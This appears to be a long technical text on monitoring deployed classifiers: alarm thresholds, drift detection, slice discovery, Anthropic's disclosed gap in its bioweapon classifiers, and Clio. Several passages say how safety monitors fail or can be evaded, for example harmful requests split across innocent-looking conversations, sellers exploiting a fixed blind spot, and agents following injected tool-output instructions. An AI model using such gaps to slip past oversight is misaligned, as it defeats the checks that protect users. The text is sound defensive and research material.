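If the site tracked 100 kinds of ad separately, one false alarm every 3.5 years for each kind would add up to about one every two weeks, and the staff might stop taking alarms seriously. With the higher level, the site would get one about every three months. The better choice depends on how bad a week of undetected misses is compared with an unnecessary investigation.

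The same trade-off arises over much shorter periods. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, monitored individual answers while a language model was writing them. A second model scored the answer after each step, and the monitor raised an alarm as soon as a score fell below a fixed threshold. On mathematical problems, this simple rule flagged wrong solutions after about half of the steps. More complicated sequential tests caught more wrong solutions, but much later.

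To choose the threshold, Schirmer and colleagues used labelled examples. Suppose an operator has 199 harmless answers and accepts false alarms on 5% of harmless answers. One of their two methods picks the strictest threshold at which

(false alarms among the examples + 1) ÷ (number of examples + 1) ≤ 5%

which here allows nine false alarms. Averaged over the sets of examples the operator might have collected, the false-alarm rate then stays within 5%. The guarantee holds only if the examples come from the same population as the answers the monitor will later see, so it lapses when the traffic drifts.

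The monitor also depends on the quality of the scores. It caught nearly all of one collection of harmful answers using a scoring model trained specially for that collection, but fewer than 80% when it used a general-purpose safety classifier on conversations in which people had tried to provoke harmful answers.

### Repeated tests

An analyst who knows basic statistics might skip the CUSUM and test each week whether the count is significantly high at the 5% level. Such a test has a 5% chance of a false alarm each time she runs it. Over n independent weeks, the chance of at least one false alarm is

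1 − (1 − 0.05)^n

*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) gives the chance of at least one false alarm as 22.6% over 5 opportunities, 40.1% over 10 and 64.2% over 20. Over a year of weekly tests, the chance is 93%. If each test instead uses all the data collected so far, the results resemble each other from week to week and the chance rises more slowly, but it still approaches 100% as testing continues.

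Gao studied AI agents that may trigger an alarm several times during one task. He tested monitors that read a model's internal activations to predict whether it would follow a malicious instruction hidden in a tool's output. At thresholds intended to give false alarms on 10% of tasks, two monitors did so on 18.7% and 20.0%. The thresholds had met the target on the data used to set them, so a threshold that limits false alarms on past data may not limit them as well on new data.

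He also gives the smallest number of independent harmless cases needed to set a threshold with any confidence:

number of cases ≥ ln(δ) ÷ ln(1 − α)

Here α is the acceptable false-alarm rate and δ is the acceptable chance that the true rate exceeds α. With both at 5%, the minimum is 59, so the advertising site would need more than a year of its own quiet weeks to set an alarm this way, without assuming a Poisson distribution.

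Confidence sequences let an analyst check the results as often as she likes. An ordinary 95% confidence interval has a 95% chance of containing the true value at one time chosen in advance. A 95% confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one for each point in time, with a 95% chance that all of them contain the true value, provided that value doesn't change.

The analyst can build such a sequence by betting. Suppose she starts with an imaginary stake of $1 and bets that more than 0.1% of the passed ads are counterfeit. Her stake doubles whenever a labelled ad turns out to be counterfeit and shrinks by about 0.1% whenever one is harmless. If the true rate is 0.1%, the bet is fair, and by Ville's inequality her stake has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20, no matter how long she continues or how often she checks. She can therefore raise an alarm at $20 with at most a 5% chance of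 a false alarm. To get a confidence sequence, she runs similar bets against every possible rate and keeps the rates for which her stake has not reached $20.

In a week with x misses among 5,000 ads, this bet multiplies her stake by about 2^(x − 7.2), the same ratio as in the CUSUM. But after the six weeks in the table, her stake would be only about $13, because she lost money in the first three. Another week with ten misses would raise it to about $90, so her alarm would come a week after the CUSUM's.

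After a quiet year, her losses would leave so small a stake that she might need another year of doubled misses to recover. The CUSUM avoids this by restarting at $1 whenever the stake falls below that, but the 5% limit then no longer holds, and false alarms will eventually occur. Practical betting methods reduce these losses by adjusting the size of the bet to earlier results.

*Tracking the Risk of a Deployed Model and Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2022) applied confidence sequences to the errors of deployed models. Before deployment, the operator computes an upper bound on the error rate. After deployment, the operator updates a lower bound on the current error rate as each labelled item arrives, and raises an alarm when this lower bound exceeds the earlier upper bound plus a tolerance. A change in the traffic that does not affect the error rate therefore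 rarely sets off an alarm.

The method needs labels for the deployed model's items. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) replaces the true errors with the predictions of a second model, trained to estimate where the first one goes wrong. This works only if the second model can detect the new errors. On the advertising site, an error estimator trained on last year's mistakes might miss the errors caused by a trick that sellers discovered last week.

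### Comparing scores without labels

Most attempts to do without labels look for changes in the classifier's scores. The site records the scores from a period when the classifier was working well and compares them with the latest ones. A standard measure of the difference is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic:

D = the largest value, over all scores x, of |F(x) − R(x)|

F(x) is the share of recent ads that score x or less, and R(x) is the same share in the reference period. If 90% of ads scored 0.3 or less in the reference period and 78% do now, D is at least 0.12. Unlike a comparison of averages, D responds to any change in the shape of the distribution. For a single comparison of two samples of 1,000 ads, a D above about 0.06 is significant at the 5% level.

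*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) tested this method on four classifiers that judge text sent to or written by language models. After each new item, the monitor compared the most recent 100 or 200 scores with a fixed reference. Because it made so many comparisons, the textbook cut-off would have produced too many false alarms. Leong therefore ran the monitor on 50 streams with no change and set the cut-off so that about 3% of them would have exceeded it.

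The test ran each combination of the four classifiers, five kinds of change and the two window lengths 20 times with different random numbers, for a total of 800 runs. In 86.8% of them, the monitor raised an alarm after the change and raised no alarm on a matching stream without the change. With a window of 100, the alarm came after about 40 items on average.

These results look better than they would on most real services because the changes were large. The reference prompts were harmless, while most prompts after the change were harmful, and a working classifier scores the two very differently. An alarm shows that the scores have changed, but Leong stresses that it does not show that the classifier has become less accurate. In this test, a classifier that judged every new prompt correctly could still have set off the alarm.

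False alarms were also 5.4 times as frequent when the traffic was as mixed as on a real service, unless the monitor was first recalibrated on representative traffic. A prompt about cooking and one about medication may both be harmless but receive different scores, so a window can look unusual only because it contains more of one kind of prompt. In a separate comparison, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov monitor raised false alarms on 2.0% to 9.5% of unchanged streams, depending on the classifier, while a monitor based on a betting test raised them on at most 1.0%.

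The study is a preprint by a single author, who regenerated the results after correcting two errors in the detection code. It is good evidence that the method detects large and sudden changes, but not that its detection rate would carry over to another service.

A site that uses such a monitor also has to decide when to update its reference. If the reference is from last year, seasonal changes will keep setting off alarms. But if the site replaces the reference every week, the monitor may miss a change that spreads slowly over three months, because each week may differ too little from the one before to set off an alarm.

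### Drift that does no harm and gaps that leave no trace

Suppose the advertising site compares 1,000 recent scores with a reference sample in early December, when people are selling unwanted designer bags before Christmas. The bags are genuine, but their ads score between 0.3 and 0.6 because they mention luxury brands. The share of ads in this range rises from 8% to 20%, which increases D to about 0.12. This is twice the usual cut-off, so the monitor raises an alarm, even though the classifier has passed all these ads correctly and misses the same number of counterfeits as in November.

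In February, sellers of counterfeit watches discover that the classifier makes little use of photographs. The number of counterfeit ads that show the brand only in the photograph grows from 90 a day to 2,000, and all of them score below 0.3, as ads for sofas do. The total number of counterfeit ads the site misses rises from 990 a day to 2,900.

The score monitor does not react. The additional ads make up only 0.19% of the day's traffic, so D cannot rise by more than 0.0019, even if their scores were unlike any others. To detect a difference that small, the site would have to compare about a million scores with another million. Because the watch ads get scores similar to those of harmless ads, the actual difference is smaller, and even that many scores may not be enough. The flag rate hardly changes either, because the site flags as many ads as before.

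The weekly sample of 5,000 passed ads would now contain about 15 counterfeits instead of five. The CUSUM would probably raise an alarm in the first or second week.

Leong's average delay of 40 items points to the same limitation. After 40 items, new traffic can make up as much as 40% of a 100-item window. On the advertising site, a window of that size would usually contain none of the new watches.

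The site could compare embeddings as well as scores. Leong describes a detector that measures the maximum mean discrepancy, a distance between two sets of embeddings. It can detect a new kind of item even if the scores stay the same, because the embeddings contain information that the classifier does not use. But 0.19% of the traffic is a small change for this detector too, and the detector would also react to the Christmas bags.

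Score monitoring is still worthwhile because it takes almost no effort and responds to large faults within minutes. If an update stopped the photographs from reaching the classifier, many scores might change at once, and the site could notice without waiting a week for labels. The site could also use a rise in scores just below the threshold to decide where to label more ads. But steady scores are not evidence that the number of misses has stayed the same.

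### When the classifier does not run

A classifier can fail by returning no score rather than a wrong one. Leong found an example in reasoning models, which write out hidden intermediate steps before they answer. An operator using such a model as a classifier may limit its output length to save money. If the model reaches the limit before finishing its hidden steps, it returns nothing, and the surrounding software may replace the missing score with a default value.

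OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro returned no valid scores for 100 prompts when limited to 16 tokens (short pieces of text). With a limit of 46 tokens, o3 returned valid scores for about half of the simple harmless prompts, but it needed 117 tokens to do the same for harmful prompts with a string of extra text attached. At a limit of 80, most of the harmless prompts would have received a score and most of the harmful ones would not. The test does not show whether the harmful content, the length or the extra text caused the difference. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may need different limits, but an operator can always count the empty answers.

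A much larger gap occurred at Anthropic, which uses classifiers to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The company also pays outside contractors to converse with the models and rate their answers. From May 2025, when Anthropic first deployed models with these safeguards, until April 2026, the classifiers did not run on any of the contractors' traffic. Anthropic disclosed this in its August 2026 Risk Report, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026).

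Roughly 50,000 people had access and generated about 133 million exchanges. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Zvi, 2026) repeats both figures from the report. Some accounts describe these as 133 million conversations, but one conversation can contain many exchanges.

The cause was a setting meant only for internal use, which turned off the logging along with the blocking, so nobody received a record of what the classifiers would have flagged. Anthropic later had its model Claude Sonnet 5 search everything people had written on the platforms during those months. The search marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and 378 came from exercises in which contractors were supposed to provoke harmful answers. Employees read the remaining 62, along with 30 from the exercises, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap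 increased the real-world risk, but it also concluded, as quoted by The Next Web, that there is now "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us".

None of the methods for detecting change would have found this gap, because the classifiers had been off from the first day. The number of flags was zero in May 2025 and remained zero. Three simple counts would have been enough to find the gap, but the site or company has to compare each count with its expected value, not just with last week's.

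The first is coverage:

coverage = items with a valid score ÷ items the system handled

The contractors generated around 400,000 exchanges a day, and the classifiers scored none of them, so coverage (the share of items scored) was 0%. Coverage has to be computed separately for each route by which items arrive. If the advertising site introduced an upload tool for dealers that bypassed the classifier and accounted for 20,000 of its million daily ads, coverage and the flag rate would both be zero for that tool. Overall coverage would still be 98%, and the overall flag rate would fall only from 1% to 0.98% if dealers' ads had previously been flagged as often as others.

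The second is the number of flags on each route. Eleven months without a flag should have looked suspicious on a platform where people were paid to provoke harmful answers. The later search marked about 25 transcripts a week on average, although Sonnet 5 and the original classifiers would not have flagged exactly the same ones, and the exercises may have been concentrated in certain months.

For the third count, the company sends known violating items through each route and checks how many the classifier stops. These test items also reveal a classifier that runs but returns a default score for everything. Such scores could be mistaken for valid ones in a careless coverage count. A commentary on the incident, *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026), recommends using such test items, matching records of what enters a system against records of what leaves it, and keeping the log separate from the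 switch that turns off blocking.

Some monitors are meant to check only a fraction of actions. One that Anthropic uses on its employees' AI agents is supposed to check 25% of certain potentially consequential actions, according to the passages that Zvi quotes. If its log contained only 15% of them, something would be wrong, even if the monitor produced plenty of results every day.

The same counts are useful for other filters. Zvi also quotes Anthropic's account of filters that were supposed to keep certain transcripts out of its training data. Because of a configuration error, they removed none of these transcripts for several generations of models. Anthropic found the problem only while investigating odd behaviour in a recent model. Counting the documents each filter removed could have revealed it before training began.

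All of this requires the company to know that a route exists. Anthropic's previous Risk Report, published in February 2026 while the gap was still open, did not consider the contractor platforms as a possible source of risk. A company should therefore count the items it handles from a record that every request creates, such as the billing record for computing time. If the billing record shows 1,020,000 ads and the listed routes account for only 1,000,000, the site can look for the other 20,000.

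## Locating the kinds of item on which errors gather

When the weekly audit shows a rise in missed ads, the site still doesn't know which kinds of ads account for it. It can compare error rates between groups it already records, or have a program search for groups nobody has thought of.

### Slices named in advance

The site knows each ad's language, region and product type, and the age of the seller's account. Each of these properties divides the ads into slices. Suppose labellers have found 100 counterfeits in a random sample of 100,000 passed ads, so that each one stands for 9.9 missed ads a day. Sorted by account age, the counterfeits look like this:

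| Age of account | Counterfeits flagged per day | Misses found in the sample | Estimated misses per day | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under a week | 5,000 | 20 | 198 | 4% |
| A week to a year | 2,400 | 30 | 297 | 11% |
| Over a year | 600 | 50 | 495 | 45% |
| All | 8,000 | 100 | 990 | 11% |

The classifier misses almost half of the counterfeits from the oldest accounts. With 50 misses found, the 95% interval for that slice's miss rate runs from about 38% to 52%, so chance does not explain the difference. Perhaps the training data contained few counterfeits from old accounts, and the classifier learned to treat age as a sign of honesty. Counterfeiters who buy old accounts would benefit from this. A reviewer who saw only flagged ads would probably have worried about new accounts instead, because most of the flagged counterfeits come from them.

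Combining properties soon produces too many slices. Ten languages, 20 regions, 30 product types and the three age groups give 18,000 combinations, far too many for 100 missed counterfeits. Some combinations may not occur in the sample.

Metzen, Hutmacher and colleagues (2023), in *Identification of Systematic Errors of Image Classifiers on Rare Subgroups*, dealt with this by having an image generator produce pictures for each combination of properties they wanted to test. They limited the number of combinations by using combinatorial testing, which can require, for example, that every pair of values occurs together at least once. On the advertising site, this might take little more than 600 combinations, the number of pairs of region and product type. The researchers found kinds of minivan picture that one classifier often mistook for snowploughs and another for police vans. However, a generated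 picture does not always match its description, so a high error rate on such pictures still needs checking on real ones.

Metzen and colleagues also make the definition of a systematic error more precise. They subtract the error that even the best possible classifier would make on a slice:

excess risk = the classifier's risk on the slice − the lowest risk achievable on the slice

If a slice consists of photographs too blurred for anyone to recognise a brand, a high risk, meaning a high average error, is unavoidable, and we can learn little about the classifier from it. But the same risk on ads that experts can easily judge suggests a fault that the site may be able to repair.

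### A health-risk score compared by race

Some systematic errors show up only when items with the same score are compared. A well-known example is an algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for extra help with complex health needs. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) found that Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same risk score, and had more signs of uncontrolled illness.

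The algorithm predicted how much a patient's care would cost, not how ill the patient was. Black patients had less access to care, so their care cost less than that of other equally ill patients, and the algorithm scored them too low. Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that correcting this would raise the share of Black patients among those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The researchers needed a separate measure of health as their reference label to expose the fault. Comparing average scores would not have exposed it, since a lower average could mean that one group was healthier. Checking the predictions against actual costs would not have been enough either, because a score can predict costs equally well for both groups and still underestimate how ill one of them is.

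The advertising site can make the same comparison. Suppose labellers check passed ads that scored between 0.8 and 0.9, and find that 5% of the English ads and 30% of the Polish ads are counterfeit. The score then understates the risk of Polish ads relative to English ones, and a single threshold of 0.9 lets more Polish counterfeits through.

*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* points out that the study covered one algorithm at one academic medical centre. The researchers later developed a fairer and more accurate version. Withholding race from an algorithm does not prevent such errors. *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* describes a risk algorithm that did not use race and underestimated the risk of Black participants, possibly in part because their family histories of disease were less completely recorded. Black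 participants made up 66.1% of the half with the highest predicted risk, compared with 74.4% when the algorithm took race into account.

### Searching for slices that nobody has named

Comparing recorded groups would not help with classifier B, which misses counterfeits that show the brand only in the photograph. The site has no field for where the brand appears, so nobody can sort by it.

Slice discovery methods look for such groups automatically. They need a set of labelled items and the classifier's loss on each one. The loss is a number for how wrong the classifier was, and it is highest when the classifier was confident and mistaken. Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, state the aim as finding a slice for which

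average loss in the slice > average loss over all items + ε

where ε is a margin chosen in advance. If the loss is simply 1 for an error and 0 for a correct decision, the average loss is the error rate. The items should not come from the training data, because a large model may fit those almost perfectly and make few errors on them.

The slice also has to be coherent, meaning that its items share something a person can recognise. Without this condition, the best answer would always be the set of all errors, which has an error rate of 100% but no common property.

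A neural network's last hidden layer turns each item into a list of several hundred numbers, called the item's representation. Similar items tend to get similar representations. The spotlight method, from *The Spotlight* (d'Eon, d'Eon and colleagues, 2021), therefore looks for groups of similar items with high error by searching the space of representations for a region where the average loss is high.

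A spotlight has a centre μ and a precision τ, and a larger τ makes it narrower. Each item with representation x receives the weight

k = max(1 − τ × (distance from x to μ)², 0)

An item at the centre has a weight of 1, and the weight falls to zero with distance. Suppose τ is 0.25 and four ads lie at squared distances of 0, 1, 2 and 5 from the centre. Their weights are 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0. If the classifier judged only the third ad correctly, the weighted error rate is (1 + 0.75) ÷ (1 + 0.75 + 0.5), or about 78%. The error on the fourth ad does not count because it lies outside the spotlight.

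The program then searches for the μ and τ that maximize the weighted average loss. The weights must add up to at least a minimum size S, since otherwise the spotlight would shrink to the single worst item. The spotlight starts wide enough to cover the whole dataset. Over 5,000 small adjustments, the program gradually lowers the required size until it is close to S, so the spotlight narrows as it moves towards a region with many errors.

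To find a second slice, the program reduces the loss of each item according to its weight in the first spotlight and searches again. People then examine the items with the highest weights and try to work out what those items have in common. d'Eon and colleagues set S to 2% of the data for images and 5% for other data. Much smaller spotlights showed no clear theme, and much larger ones mixed several themes. Each search took less than a minute on one graphics processor.

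The researchers tested the method on 20,000 Amazon reviews, using a popular classifier that labels text as positive or negative. The first spotlight contained reviews in Spanish, which the classifier consistently labelled negative because it had learned only from English text. The second contained long-winded reviews of novels, and the third contained reviews that mentioned returns and customer service. Reading the reviews was not enough to recognise these themes, so the researchers had to list the words that were unusually common in each spotlight.

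Reading the worst errors would have been less useful, because the reviews with the highest loss were almost all mislabelled. One such review complained that a CD was "a waste of money" but had a rating of four or five stars. The program had judged these reviews correctly.

The spotlight depends on what the classifier represents. d'Eon and colleagues warn that if a model has learned to recognise the background of a picture instead of the bird in it, its representations may contain little information about the bird. Classifier B has the same problem. It hardly uses photographs, so a counterfeit watch with no brand in the text may lie next to a genuine one in its representation space, and no spotlight could separate them. The site would do better with representations from another model that processes photographs. Domino, a 2022 method, works this way. According to *CASPER* (2026), it uses embeddings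 that place images and text in a common space, which also lets it match each slice with a descriptive phrase.

The site should also limit its search to known counterfeits, both flagged and missed, and look for regions where the missed ones are concentrated. Only about one in a thousand passed ads is a missed counterfeit, so a spotlight covering 2% of passed ads would contain mostly harmless ones.

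### What newer methods add

Yu and colleagues build coherence directly into the search. They link each item to its nearest neighbours, using embeddings from a separate model, and define a slice's manifold compactness as

compactness = number of links between items in the slice ÷ number of items in the slice

This measure can recognise a long, curved group of similar items, which a round spotlight would cover only in part. Their program gives each item a weight w between 0 and 1 and maximises

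Σ w × loss + λ × Σ (w × w′ for each link)

where w and w′ are the weights of the two linked items, and λ sets how much coherence counts relative to loss. The weights may not add up to more than a chosen share of the data.

They tested this on a classifier of toxic comments, which recognised 61.2% of the toxic ones overall. In the slice their method found, the classifier recognised only 25.2%, compared with 48.6% in the slice the spotlight found. The comments in their slice mostly expressed a positive attitude towards minority groups, so the classifier seems to have treated this as a sign that a comment was harmless. ChatGPT suggested this description of the slice after comparing ten of its comments with ten others, and the researchers then checked it.

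A person who already suspects a pattern can speed up the search by labelling a few well-chosen items. In *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025) train a small program to recognise members of a slice. The program repeatedly picks the item whose membership it predicts with the least certainty, and a person decides whether that item belongs. For comments with many "disagree" reactions, the best version reached 85.8% accuracy with 250 of the 12,504 possible labels. Across several slices, 2% to 10% of the labels were enough for competitive results.

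Slices with typical words, such as comments about women or Christians, needed only a few hundred labels. Some slices based on readers' reactions hardly improved with fewer than 1,000. Accuracy can be misleading here, as it can for the classifier itself, if few comments belong to the slice. Still, the method suits a reviewer on the advertising site who has noticed two "inspired by" perfumes and wants to find the rest.

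Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *CB-SLICE*, try to explain a slice as well as find it. Their method works on concept bottleneck models, which first predict whether an item has certain named properties, or concepts, and then classify the item from those predictions alone. For an ad, the concepts might be "logo in the photograph" or "price far below retail". The method takes the items the model got wrong, identifies the concepts that most influence the model's decisions, and groups errors in which the model scored those concepts similarly. It then describes each group by the concepts that most determine which items belong to it.

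In one test, a model had to tell land birds from water birds. The researchers already knew that the background was misleading, but the model still classified about 80% of the land birds on water correctly. Their method found a group of errors in which the model had also wrongly judged the bird to be medium-sized. About 94% of the medium-sized birds in the data were water birds. This explanation is more useful than "wrong background", but somebody has to label the concepts first, and the method can't identify a property that nobody labeled.

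It is difficult to say which of these methods is best. Researchers usually test them on data in which they already know the error slices, and measure precision@10, the share of the ten items most typical of a discovered slice that belong to the known one. The results vary greatly between tests:

| Test | Spotlight | Domino | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues, three types of slice | 29% to 43% | 36% to 53% | 47% to 61% |
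| Konforti and colleagues, four datasets | 0% to 20% | 41% to 86% | 78% to 100% |

Both teams found that their own method performed best. The spotlight did especially badly in the second test, where several of the models had learned misleading features such as backgrounds. D'Eon and colleagues had warned about this situation. Yu and colleagues also report that their slices are the most compact, but this is weak evidence because their method directly maximises compactness.

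Precision@10 does not show how many of the slice's other members the method found. *GH-ESD* (2025) explains that researchers rarely measure this because the result depends on how they match discovered slices to known ones. One method may report a single slice of "watches", for example, while another reports "gold watches" and "watches photographed on a wrist". At a real site, nobody has a list of the true slices to match against. A slice that matches none of the known ones may be an important discovery or a meaningless group, and Konforti and colleagues could judge their unmatched slices only by inspection.

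### Clio and live conversations

All of these methods need labelled items, but an AI developer handles far more conversations than people can label. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes an Anthropic system of the same name that groups real conversations by subject and can then compare two judgements of each group.

First, a language model summarises each conversation, leaving out private information. A summary might state what the user asked for, for example. Clio also records simple facts such as the number of turns. It then converts the summaries into embeddings and groups them with k-means, a standard method that assigns each item to the nearest of a fixed number of centres and moves the centres until the groups stop changing. A model reads examples from each cluster and writes a title and a short description. Finally, Clio arranges the clusters, which can number in the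 thousands, into broader categories that an analyst can browse.

Grouping by meaning has an advantage over searching for words because two users can make the same request in different languages or formats. To test Clio, Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 artificial conversations on known subjects. It assigned 94% of them to the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

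To check Anthropic's safety classifiers, the team took a random sample of conversations from the consumer version of Claude. A version of Claude from June 2024 gave each conversation a concern score from 1 (least likely to be harmful) to 5 (most likely). For each cluster of conversations, the team compared the average concern score with the classifiers' flag rate.

On the advertising site, such a comparison might look like this, if the second judge can see the photographs:

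| Cluster | Flag rate | Average concern score | What to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watches described as replicas | 85% | 4.6 | Nothing urgent, since both agree |
| Books about forgery | 30% | 1.3 | Possible false positives |
| Watches with no brand in the text | 1% | 3.8 | Possible misses |
| Sofas | 0.02% | 1.0 | Nothing urgent, since both agree |

At Anthropic, clusters with higher concern scores tended to have higher flag rates. The correlation was 0.71, so a straight line based on concern scores would account for about half of the variation in flag rates (0.71² ≈ 0.5). The clusters furthest from this trend were the ones worth investigating.

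The classifiers flagged several harmless kinds of conversation too often. One was help with résumés and job applications, possibly because these contain many personal details, as do forbidden attempts to track people. Others were programming questions about security or networking, and creature combat statistics from the game Dungeons & Dragons, which are full of words such as "attack" and "damage".

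The classifiers also flagged some worrying kinds of conversation too rarely. They often missed translations of sexually explicit content, although Anthropic's rules forbade such translations. They flagged 60% of the conversations in a cluster about writing an uncensored novel with extreme sexual and violent content, and 31% of those in a cluster of unconstrained role-play with sensitive themes.

These percentages are not miss rates. If every conversation in the role-play cluster broke the rules, the classifiers missed 69% of the violations. If only half did, and the classifiers flagged no harmless ones, they missed 38%. Somebody has to label conversations from the cluster to find the actual miss rate. A missed conversation also does not prove that the user obtained anything harmful, because Claude may have refused.

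Clio can also reveal problems that exist even when every item is judged correctly. In one cluster, many accounts had asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No individual conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but investigators found that the accounts were working together and removed them. For such safety investigations, Anthropic switches off Clio's minimum cluster size, which otherwise protects the privacy of small groups, and lets a few authorised employees trace results back to accounts.

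### What a comparison of clusters can miss

The concern score comes from another language model, which Tamkin and colleagues treated as correct for this comparison. Like any labelling model, it may make the same errors as the classifiers. A harmful cluster that both miss looks like the sofas in the table and raises the correlation. The remedy is again to have people label a few random conversations from clusters where the two agree.

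Clustering by subject also hides some errors by spreading them across many clusters. Suppose the classifiers fail on conversations in one language, which make up 1% of every cluster. Even if they flag none of these conversations, each cluster's flag rate falls by at most one percentage point. Analysts would have to group the conversations by language to find the problem. They can do this because Clio records the language, but they can't group conversations by a property that nobody thought to extract.

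A single rare event does not form a cluster. A conversation in which a user obtains instructions for a weapon may matter more than 10,000 explicit stories, but it may end up in a large group about chemistry homework. Someone who spreads a harmful project over many innocent-looking requests is also hard to detect unless each summary covers several conversations from the same account.

Each step can introduce errors. The summary may miss sarcasm, k-means may put an unusual conversation in an unsuitable group, and a title may describe only part of a cluster. Rajani, Liang and colleagues (2022) had a similar problem with *SEAL*, an earlier tool that used a language model to name groups of errors. The names of groups with more than 25 texts often became as vague as "movie reviews", so the researchers divided the groups further. Tamkin and colleagues treat Clio's output as a source of leads, and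 Anthropic takes no automatic action against accounts based on a cluster alone.

### False discoveries

Testing many groups at once produces false alarms, just as repeating a test every week does. If a site tests 200 clusters at the 5% level and none of them has a real problem, about ten will still appear to have one.

Suppose the advertising site sorts its flagged ads into 200 clusters, and labellers judge 80 ads from each. In an ordinary cluster, 10% of the flags are wrong, so the labellers find eight wrongful flags on average. By chance, they find 13 or more in 5.4% of ordinary clusters, and no other cutoff comes closer to 5%. If all 200 clusters were ordinary, about 11 would still reach 13 wrongful flags. The error rate in the samples from those clusters would average 17%, and people would probably find a plausible explanation for each cluster.

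Now suppose that 180 clusters are ordinary and 20 are bad, with 25% of their flags wrong. The site would report nearly all the bad clusters but also about ten ordinary ones, so a third of its discoveries would be false.

The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. Each cluster then has to pass at the 0.025% level, which takes 20 wrongful flags. This almost eliminates false discoveries, but the site would find only about 11 of the 20 bad clusters.

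It is usually better to control the false discovery rate, the average share of reported clusters that are false discoveries. The statisticians Benjamini and Hochberg published the standard procedure in 1995. For each cluster, the site computes a p-value, the probability that an ordinary cluster would have at least as many wrongful flags. It sorts the clusters from the smallest p-value to the largest and finds the last position i at which

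p-value ≤ i × q ÷ number of clusters

Here q is the acceptable false discovery rate. The site reports that cluster and all those before it. With q = 10% and 200 clusters, the limit is 0.0005 for the first cluster, 0.001 for the second and 0.009 for the eighteenth. In the example, a cluster with 16 wrongful flags has a p-value of 0.0053 and typically comes about eighteenth, so it passes. A cluster with 15 wrongful flags has a p-value of 0.012 and usually fails.

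The last row of the table shows another solution, which is to label 80 new ads from every cluster that reached 13 the first time.

| Rule | Wrongful flags needed among 80 ads | Bad clusters found, of 20 | Ordinary clusters reported, of 180 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each cluster at about the 5% level | 13 | 19.6 | 9.7 |
| Bonferroni | 20 | 10.9 | 0.02 |
| False discovery rate of 10% | Typically 16 | 17.6 | 1.0 |
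| About the 5% level, then again on new ads | 13 both times | 19.1 | 0.5 |

The second round takes about 2,300 labels, or five reviewer days, on top of the first round's 16,000 labels. It also gives an unbiased estimate of each cluster's error rate, because the site did not use results on the new ads to choose the clusters. An ordinary cluster that appeared to have 17% wrongful flags in the first round will have about 10% in the second.

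A fresh sample matters even more when a program has searched for the slices. The spotlight can take any position and many widths, so there is no definite number of tests to correct for. Hedderich and colleagues report that some methods for mining word patterns find hundreds of thousands of "significant" ones even in small datasets, and that most methods for mining rules find millions in pure noise. Their method keeps a pattern only if it shortens the total description of the data, including the description of the pattern itself. This removes many accidental patterns, but the site would still need new ads to measure the error rate on the patterns that remain.

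The results of *SEAL* include both convincing and doubtful slices. One classifier judged 95% of restaurant and business reviews correctly, but only 90% of 574 reviews of clubs. It therefore made about 57 errors on clubs where 29 would be normal, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. It also judged only 72% of reviews of waterfront businesses correctly, but there were just 11 of these, so it made three errors. A random group of 11 reviews would contain three or more errors about 1.5% of the time, and *SEAL* is more likely to find such groups because it searches among the reviews with the highest loss.

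Clio's plots need the same caution. Suppose a cluster contains 20 sampled conversations and the true flag rate is 5%. In 1.6% of such clusters, the classifiers will flag four or more conversations, an apparent rate of at least 20%, so 3,000 such clusters would produce nearly 50 apparent outliers. Retraining a classifier to stop it flagging résumés could cause new errors elsewhere, so the site or company should first collect new conversations that fit the description and have people label them.

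## Testing whether the boundary is being exploited

Suppose labellers on the advertising site have confirmed that the classifier misses most counterfeit watches whose brand appears only in the photograph. The site still doesn't know whether sellers are exploiting this. If they are, the number of misses will keep growing until the site fixes the error. Otherwise, the fix can probably wait for the next retraining.

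### When changing an item pays

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models the problem as a game between two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a classifier. Contestant studies it and may change his features before Jury classifies him, but every change takes some effort or money. In the opening example, a school admits children according to the number of books at home, which predicts success at school. Parents who learn about this can fill the attic with unread books.

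Contestant changes his features if

cost of the cheapest change that gets him accepted < gain from being accepted

In the paper, a rejection is worth −1 to an applicant and an acceptance is worth +1. He gains 2 by going from rejected to accepted, so he makes any change that gets him accepted and costs less than 2.

On the advertising site, suppose a counterfeit ad that stays up earns its seller $8. He can lower its score by making it less explicit, but then fewer buyers understand what he is selling, and each reduction of 0.01 costs him $1 in lost sales. If the threshold is 0.9, getting an ad that would score 0.95 below it costs about $5, which is worthwhile. Doing the same for an ad that would score 0.99 costs about $9, so he doesn't try.

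Sellers therefore change the ads that would have scored between 0.90 and 0.98. They stop as soon as an ad scores below 0.90, because further changes would cost money without benefit. As a result, many ads score just below the threshold and few score just above it.

If the site knew these costs, it could lower the threshold to 0.82. Nobody could then profitably disguise an ad that would have scored 0.90 or more, but honest sellers whose ads score between 0.82 and 0.90 would have to change their ads too. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020) has a similar example in which everyone with a value of at least 50 deserves to pass. If Jury publishes a cut-off of 52, she makes no mistakes, but people at 50 and 51 have to pay to reach 52.

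A fixed region of errors is especially profitable because a seller has to find it only once. If the search costs D, and each ad earns g but costs c to adapt, the search has paid off after n ads when

n × (g − c) > D

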